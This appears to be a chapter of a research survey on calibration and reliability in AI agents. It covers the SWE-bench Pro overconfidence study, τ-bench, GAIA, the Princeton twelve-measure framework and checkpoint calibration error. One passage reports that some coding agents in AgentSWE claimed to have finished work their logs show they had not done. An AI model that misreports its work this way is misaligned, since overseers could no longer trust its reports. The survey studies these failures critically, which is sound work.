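These scores don't measure confidence, but FrontierCode raises a problem for measuring it in programming. The agent's LOG_WARNING patch works, but the maintainer would not accept it. If the agent is 90% sure the patch is correct, whether it is right depends on what "correct" means. If a tester asks "Is this correct?" and then grades by the maintainer's standard, some of the overconfidence they find will come from the ambiguity of the question.

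### Early work on confidence in generated code

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Codex on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. It compared confidence figures based on token probabilities with those based on the models' own verdicts on the code, and found that most were poorly calibrated. Platt scaling, the two-parameter correction described earlier, often helped, but it needs code samples already known to be right or wrong.

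Those models each wrote code in one reply. An agent working on a large project may read dozens of files and try several fixes before finishing, so there are more points at which to ask how likely it is to succeed.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates at each of these points. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across about four files on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 then attempted them. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success:

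- Before the work, it could read the task and the project's code.
- During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and the changed code.

In another version of the last stage, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The estimating agents could read files but could not change them or see the test results.

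Each cell below gives the mean estimate, followed by the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
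| After | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

In an ordinary review after the work was done, estimates of the chance of success were 34 to 55 percentage points too high, and 72% of the patches that failed received an estimate of at least 70%. A business that accepted every patch with an estimate that high would accept most of the bad ones.

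The estimates fell as the work went on, but for GPT and Claude the drop did not help predict failure. Claude's estimates fell in 97% of runs, and by more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). At the 75% mark, Claude's mean estimate was 10 points below its true success rate, so the paper is not quite right that all its results show overconfidence. When the second agent saw a finished patch instead of work in progress, its mean estimate rose to 61%.

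Brier scores show how little the estimates were worth as they stood. The last row is the score for always stating the model's overall success rate:

| Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Always the overall rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

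The constant forecast does best in every column. It has the advantage of using the true rate, but a team that has tried an agent on a few dozen of its own tasks would know that rate roughly.

On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher mean estimates of success to GPT's patches than to Gemini's. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. A preference for its own work could explain GPT's estimates, but not Gemini's. Both models may have been responding to a real difference in quality, since GPT's patches succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks. All four averages were still much too high.

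### Why estimates made before the work seemed better

For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made in the ordinary review afterwards. This is odd because the reviewer had strictly more information.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the solution needed the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

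That is one example, and the overall difference could be chance. GPT's 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. Claude's intervals, 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67, overlap almost as much. The researchers find it suggestive that the earlier estimate did better for all three models. But if the timing made no difference, this would happen one time in eight with three independent comparisons, and these three are not fully independent because they use the same 100 tasks. Taking the higher of the two estimates for each task gave GPT an AUROC of 0.68, better than either estimate alone, while taking the lower one gave 0.57. This also looks like noise, since there is no obvious reason why the more optimistic estimate should rank tasks better.

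A task's apparent difficulty is also an unreliable guide to whether an agent will solve it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 tasks that none of them solved, although each needed changes to at most ten lines in one file and people had judged that each would take under an hour. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution every time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens, and the correct fix took three lines. The best agent found the right file on all 12 tasks and edited it on ten, but its patches still failed. Faulty tests may explain some of these failures. On the rest, an agent would probably be confident both before and after attempting the task.

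### What looking for bugs changed

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer considered it a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

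A bug-hunting prompt can lower ECE even if the reviewer rarely finds a bug. When most patches fail and most estimates are high, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration. Suppose a reviewer gives a working patch and a broken one each an 80% chance of being correct. If the prompt lowers both estimates to 60%, the reviewer is less overconfident but still can't tell the patches apart. Lowering them to 75% for the working patch and 45% for the broken one would show that the prompt had helped the reviewer distinguish them.

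Kaddour and colleagues tested for this by comparing how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that failed:

| | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered the estimates for successful and failed patches about equally, and AUROC did not improve. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failed patches, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Differences of this size would not be very surprising even if the prompt did nothing to help the models tell successful patches from failed ones, so the paper's description of them as a genuinely better signal is too strong. The evidence for Claude is more promising than the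 evidence for Gemini, and a few hundred more tasks might show whether Claude's improvement is real.

The bug-hunting reviewer also took an average of 23 steps, compared with 13 for the ordinary reviewer, and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Some of the benefit may therefore come from longer checking and not from the instruction to be suspicious. A fair comparison would give the ordinary reviewer the same number of steps.

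Platt scaling improved calibration even more, lowering the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01. That figure is suspiciously low, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.04 on 100 tasks by chance. The researchers may have fitted the correction to the same tasks they scored it on. Either way, because the AUROC was only 0.58, the correction must have moved nearly all the estimates close to 35%.

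### Predicting success before accepting a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had already found overconfidence in larger samples. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this ranking, although successive Claude models did improve. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning because otherwise a model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

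In a second experiment, overconfidence could lose the model money. The model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted job earned $1 if the model solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

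Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet already had some ability to rank tasks by how likely it was to succeed, and this ability did not improve, but it could not profit from it while accepting nearly everything. If a model accepts the half of its offers that it rates highest and succeeds on 65% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 15 cents per offer. Lowering every estimate can therefore help an agent that decides by a fixed threshold, even though it adds no information. This also favours the bug-hunting prompt for GPT, though recalibration would have the same effect with less work.

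Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent doing the work gave the estimates, starting after its first tool call. Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than at that first step, which counts against a general rule that early estimates are better. The two studies differ in several ways. One difference that may matter a lot is that the agents doing the work had a record of what they had tried, whereas the reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro study were given only the result.

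### Models released since then

The three models in the SWE-bench Pro study came out around the end of 2025, so the gaps it found may not hold for models in late 2026. Higher success rates alone could shrink those gaps, as higher accuracy did on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Measuring AUROC again on the same tasks would show whether newer models also tend to give their good patches higher confidence than their bad ones.

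In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol wrote complete new agents to a customer's specification. For each job, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases, and the researchers then tested it on six hidden ones, some of which covered requirements that were in the specification but not in the examples. New agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some coding agents also reported finishing work that, according to their logs, they had not done.

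Wang and colleagues' main results are scores rather than stated probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration error. They suggest that coding agents in 2026 could still mistake passing the visible tests for finishing the job. An agent that bases its confidence on those tests will be overconfident whenever they leave out much of what the customer asked for.

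## Simulated jobs run several times under changed conditions

Unlike a coding agent, which usually gets its whole assignment at the start, an agent that deals with customers has to find out what they want, and they may leave out a detail or change their minds. Researchers test this kind of work repeatedly by simulating the whole job, including the customer, and changing one condition at a time, such as the customer's wording or the format of a database's replies.

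### A customer-service job in τ-bench

In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It uses tools to read and change a database, and must follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions hidden from the agent, and can't see the agent's tool calls.

In one shop task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to choose. To pass, it must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64.

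Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that each task has only one right outcome. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked for ambiguity in the ones it rarely solved. If the instructions didn't say which card to refund, for example, the customer might name a different one each time, and the agent would look inconsistent.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if GPT-4o had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always got the same result on a given task.

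The database and instructions are identical in every run, so the variation comes from what the two models write. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from the simulated customer rather than the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are also unreliable stand-ins for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests this by putting people in the customer's place while keeping the agent and the grader the same.

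### What τ-bench's successors changed

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, developed Yao and colleagues' benchmark and has released two successors to it. One of them, τ²-bench (June 2025), lets both the agent and the customer use tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair.

τ³-bench (March 2026) corrected many of the older tasks and added two kinds of work. In the banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, some of which mention tools that appear nowhere else. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, completed about 25% of them. Even with exactly the right documents supplied, performance rose only to about 40%, so finding the documents was not the main difficulty. Sierra later put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

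The other addition is live phone calls, with accents, background noise and interruptions. According to *τ-Voice*, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of 278 tasks in clean conditions, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. With realistic sound and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. Agents often failed because they misheard a name or email address at the start and then could not confirm who was calling.

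### A question from GAIA

The 165 validation tasks in GAIA (General AI Assistants) are questions with short answers and involve no customer. To answer them, the agent may have to browse the web, run code or open an attached file. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the agent must find the population, in the latest census, of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It has to identify the country as France and the capital as Paris, then find the right figure.

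The easiest tasks take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The τ-bench agent chooses from about 15 tools, while the GAIA agent can visit any site on the web, so it can fail in many more ways.

### The Princeton study's twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used both benchmarks to test their framework. It has four dimensions and twelve measures, all scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

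| Dimension | Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs |
| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy before and after format changes |
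| | Prompt | Accuracy before and after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of runs that break one |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It uses only the Brier measure for predictability, and the two measures of actions together carry the same weight as the outcome measure or the resource measure. Safety has its own score because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

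The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempts every task five times. The study uses GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because they contained errors.

### Outcome consistency, worked by hand

If p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)².

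| Successes in five runs | p | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 |

An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

The published version corrects a formula in the preprint. The preprint estimated the variance between K runs by dividing by K − 1, but its scale required dividing by K. As a result, every task with mixed results scored zero, so four successes out of five received the same score as three. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, four readers found the mistake.

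The corrected score still overstates an agent's consistency when there are only a few runs. If an agent's true consistency is C, its expected score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of zero, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2 because some tasks will happen to go the same way four or five times. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

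Like the Brier score, outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of R can't score below (2R − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at either 5% or 95%.

### The same actions in a different order

Two successful runs can differ in which actions they take and in what order. Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking and then issues a refund. In the next run, it looks up the booking first. The mix of actions is identical, so the action-mix score is 1. To score order, the study counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two changes are needed in a sequence of three actions, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

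Agents scored higher on mix than on order, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as a weakness in planning. But part of the gap is built into the measures, because runs with the same order must have the same mix, while the reverse isn't true. A difference in order is harmless in this example, but it would matter if the agent sometimes issued the refund before checking who was asking. An auditor may want a fixed procedure, while a researcher may prefer an agent that tries different approaches.

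Resource consistency is e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for quantities such as cost and time. If each quantity's standard deviation is half its mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. An agent that costs ten cents on one run and two dollars on the next is hard to budget for, even if it always succeeds.

### How the study changed the conditions

To test rewording, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The prompt score is accuracy on these versions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. One of the paper's sample rewordings of the Eiffel Tower question mentions both France and Paris, which gives away two of the steps. Rewordings like that make a task easier and could hide losses in accuracy on others.

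For the environment test, the study changed the format of the tools' output. For example, a flight time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and "confirmed" became "CONFIRMED". The study also renamed the parameters that the agent passes to its tools, and the software translated them back before running the command.

For the fault test, the software chose each tool call for a fault with probability 0.2. Most faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections. But according to the published code, the software then retried the call itself, up to three times, with a chance of recovery of 30%, then 50%, then 70%. The agent saw a fault only if all three retries failed:

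0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The agent therefore saw faults in only about 2% of its calls. In a run with ten calls, it had about a 19% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 89% if every fault had reached it. Only a tenth of the faults were incomplete, garbled or empty replies, which an agent could mistake for a real answer. This is a mild test, so a high score on it is weak evidence that an agent can handle an unreliable system.

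After each run, the study showed the agent its full history and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the reply had no readable number, the study estimated the confidence from the number of errors in the run.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

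The table gives all twelve measures for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), with two older models for comparison. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
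| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Action mix | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Action order | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Resources | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
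| Brier | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Harm | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, failed about four-fifths of its τ-bench runs but was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. The dashboard's τ-bench figures seem to come from three runs per task rather than five. An accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (26 × 5) rounds to that percentage. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, so we can't tell from these figures whether consistency has improved.

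Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary. Failing the same tasks repeatedly could also explain some of the smaller models' consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

**Robustness.** Most agents performed well despite faults and changed formats, but the effect of rewording varied widely between models and was worse on GAIA. An agent that misreads a request on τ-bench still makes one of a few possible tool calls, while on GAIA it can start a completely different search. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rewording, but this is less surprising given that the rewording test changed every task and the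 fault test left most runs untouched.

**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models, possibly because a τ-bench customer reacts to what the agent does. Those reactions give the agent clues about whether it has succeeded, which a web page does not provide.

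The gain on τ-bench started from a low base. For most models, dropping the least confident runs worked no better than dropping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the difference was modest. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 looks higher, but its margin of error is more than 0.1 either way because only 16 of its 78 runs failed. Its Brier measure is 0.844, slightly above the 0.837 an agent would get by always stating 79.5% confidence, which is GPT-5.5's success rate. On GAIA the gap is larger, with GPT-5.5 at 0.80 and the matching constant forecast at 0.77.

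**Safety.** On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of runs and Claude 3 Haiku in 64%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these figures also depend on its accuracy.

Overall reliability rose slowly partly because of how the score works. Claude 3 Haiku already had a robustness of 0.98, so a third of its score had almost no room to improve. Most of the rise from 0.70 to 0.89 came from the Brier measure, which tends to increase with accuracy. The separate measures are more informative and support a narrower finding, that newer agents are much more accurate and better calibrated but show little sign of repeating their results more reliably.

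### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and plan to test others, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This limitation is serious because a fault in the scaffold can be mistaken for a property of the model. Before the final version, a missing software component made the GAIA agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Such failures recur on every run, so they would have raised the agent's outcome consistency.

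The study set the temperature to zero where it could, to remove one source of randomness. It acknowledges that this may overestimate reliability in ordinary use, where a higher temperature sometimes gives better accuracy. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Most of the older models therefore ran at zero while many of the newer ones did not, which could hide some improvement in consistency.

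Rabanser and colleagues chose equal weights but invite users to change them, which can change which agent scores higher. One agent on the GAIA board has an overall reliability of 0.82, above GPT-5.5's 0.79. It is more consistent (0.80 against 0.61) but has a lower Brier measure (0.72 against 0.80), and the two are about equally robust. If consistency counted for less than about a fifth of the total, GPT-5.5 would score higher. Whatever the weights, few users would prefer the other agent, because it completes only 25.7% of tasks.

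Greater capability would make measuring reliability redundant only if agents never failed, and Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep making benchmarks hard enough that agents sometimes fail. GPT-5.5's results on GAIA support them: it is more accurate than most of the 15 agents tested, but its outcome consistency is among the lowest. The case for measuring only accuracy is stronger when the job is fixed. If an agent handles a company's own refund requests with 99.9% accuracy, there is little inconsistency left to measure, though rewording or a software update could still lower that accuracy.

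### A later study with larger changes

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, June 2026) reported nearly the opposite result on robustness. The researchers ran two agents three times on each version of tasks in software repair, data processing and tool use. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the other used the Chinese model Kimi K2. Both models date from 2025 and are older than the newest models in the Princeton study.

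Rewording did limited damage, and pairs of runs with different wording still agreed on success or failure about 75% to 90% of the time. Changes to the environment did far more damage. Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 25% when it had to fetch the description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. It still used a similar mix of actions (0.93) but in a less stable order (0.55). When the tools required XML, a text format with paired tags, instead of the more common JSON, Kimi K2 wrote broken XML nearly every time and its accuracy fell to 0.1%.

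These changes are harsher than Princeton's. Reading "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" takes an agent little extra work, but writing XML takes a different skill, so failing at it arguably shows a lack of ability rather than of robustness. The issue-tracker test is closer to an ordinary change at work, where the same information moves to another system. Princeton's high robustness scores therefore probably apply only to small changes in format and occasional faults.

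Raj and colleagues also measured when two runs diverge. Early differences may only mean that the agent gathered information in a different order, while late ones can affect the result. When the researchers gave later actions more weight, GPT-5-mini's order score on the issue-tracker tasks rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so its runs differed mostly near the start. Kimi K2's score on data processing fell from 0.43 to 0.36, because its runs were still diverging as it assembled the final answer. A developer might add a check at the end of the data agent's work and make the software agent's initial plan more consistent.

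## Confidence reported during a long task

A check at the end of a run can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer, but it comes too late to stop an email that the agent sent twenty steps earlier. A person or a monitoring program needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed while it is still working, so that they can step in when a mistake is still easy to fix.

Lin and colleagues measured how soon agents make mistakes in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A planning program calculated how far the agent was from finishing, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that distance. In runs with at least one wrong step, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that first wrong step. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent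 later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, yet only 8% to 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the mistake. Task difficulty may also explain part of it, since harder tasks would produce more wrong steps and more failures.

### Multiplying the confidence in each step

One shortcut is to ask for the agent's confidence in each step and multiply the figures. Ten steps at 95% would give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for the whole task. This calculation is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently and a single failed step makes the run fail.

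Agents often break both assumptions, because they can retry a failed step and their errors are linked. An agent that misreads a customer's name at step two will probably get several later steps wrong, so errors cluster in the same few runs. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50% (if no two errors fall in the same run) to 95% (if every step fails in the same runs).

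For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Even if an agent's confidence in each step is calibrated, multiplying those figures can give the wrong probability for the whole run when the steps aren't independent. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and states 50% confidence in both. Each figure is perfectly calibrated, and their product is 25%. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the run succeeds half the time when both need heads, and never when the first needs heads and the second needs tails.

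Multiplying the confidence figures for each step gives the chance that every step succeeds if each figure is the chance that its step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Those chances are hard to estimate for late steps because few runs get that far without an error.

Positively linked errors make the product too low, while overconfidence about each step makes it too high. To compare the two effects, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, from either GSM8K or TriviaQA. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. These are the results for 150 chains of mathematics questions, each asked in a single conversation:

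| | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|
| Stated confidences multiplied | 84% |
| Actual accuracies multiplied | 37% |
| Observed | 42% |

Overconfidence raised the estimate by 47 points, and ignoring the link between errors lowered it by 5. In the other three versions of the test, errors showed almost no link, as expected, since their questions were unrelated.

In ALFWorld, each action changes what the agent faces next, and the effect of even a weak link between steps grows over a long run. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rates at each step gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, but the true figure was 62%. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%.

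### Calibration error at checkpoints

A tester can avoid multiplication by asking the agent at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed. In August 2026 Lin and colleagues proposed a score for these forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It is the ordinary ECE calculated over the forecasts from every checkpoint of every run, and it compares each forecast with how its run ended. A run with 20 checkpoints counts 20 times, so long runs carry more weight. Those 20 checkpoints also share one outcome, so testers have to resample whole runs to calculate a margin of error.

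Pooling all the checkpoints can hide calibration errors. Suppose an agent reports 60% confidence equally often at step one and step five, but 80% of those runs succeed at step one and only 40% at step five. The pooled bin has 60% confidence and 60% success, so its error is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed overconfidence gap at each step, among the runs that reach it.

### Underconfident at the start, overconfident at the end

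The first test used 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. A Qwen2.5-32B agent could search or answer, with a limit of six steps, and got 66% right.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean forecast | Runs that succeeded | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 points |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 points |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 points |
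| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 points |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 points |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 points |

The pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 does not show this pattern. Up to step three, most of the runs are the same ones, and the agent did become more confident. After that, the gap grows because most runs that would succeed had already finished, and the agent's forecasts fell too little to match the success rate of the remaining runs.

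Recalibrating all the forecasts together made the pooled score look excellent, at 0.028, but widened the gap at step six from 32 points to 41. A company that checked only the pooled score would have thought the problem was solved.

Lin and colleagues then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was more accurate than Qwen, getting 72% right, but its calibration was worse, with a TC-ECE of 0.248, about twice Qwen's. It was overconfident at every step, by 25 points at early checkpoints and 61 at late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints.

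All four agents that Lin and colleagues tested were overconfident late in their runs, including the two on ALFWorld. This may not hold for every kind of work, since Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on coding tasks were too low three-quarters of the way through. Near the end of its ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident about the whole run by 42 points, even though it was underconfident about its individual steps by 31.

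### What the step number alone predicts

An agent's forecast of success is useful only if it is more accurate than a prediction made from readily available information, such as the step number. Long runs tend to fail, so Lin and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts success from the step number alone and compared its predictions with the agents' forecasts.

The baseline formula must not use the run's final length, because that length is unknown during the run and partly reveals the outcome. On HotpotQA, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. On ALFWorld, where failed runs tend to use all 50 steps, adding the final length cut the baseline's Brier score for Qwen3.5-9B from 0.168 to almost zero, which no live monitor could match.

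On HotpotQA, the fair comparison was inconclusive for Qwen. Its forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56) but were worse calibrated, and neither difference was clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which was no better than chance because nearly all of Gemini's runs were short.

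On ALFWorld the step number won easily. The tests covered 512 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Qwen TC-ECE | Qwen Brier | Qwen AUROC | Llama TC-ECE | Llama Brier | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Forecast, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Step confidences multiplied | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
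| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

Llama's recalibrated forecast has almost no calibration error, but it is useless because it stays near 11%, the share of checkpoints that belong to successful runs. The product of the step confidences ranks runs fairly well, but it can only fall as a run continues, so it partly reflects how many steps the run has taken.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that checkpoints from failing runs usually had higher forecasts than checkpoints from successful ones. Lin and colleagues warn that anyone who trusted these forecasts would be worse off than someone who ignored them, which is true for a monitor that applies one threshold throughout the run. But the gaps they report imply that Llama's mean forecast rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, when nearly all the runs still going were failures. This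 pattern alone could push the AUROC below 0.5, even if the more confident runs at any given step were more likely to succeed. Comparing runs only at the same step would show whether they were.

These ALFWorld results come from two small models in one simulated setting, so they are weak evidence about the leading agents of late 2026. They still give good reason to include the step number in any test of a new method.

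### Estimating success from a finished run

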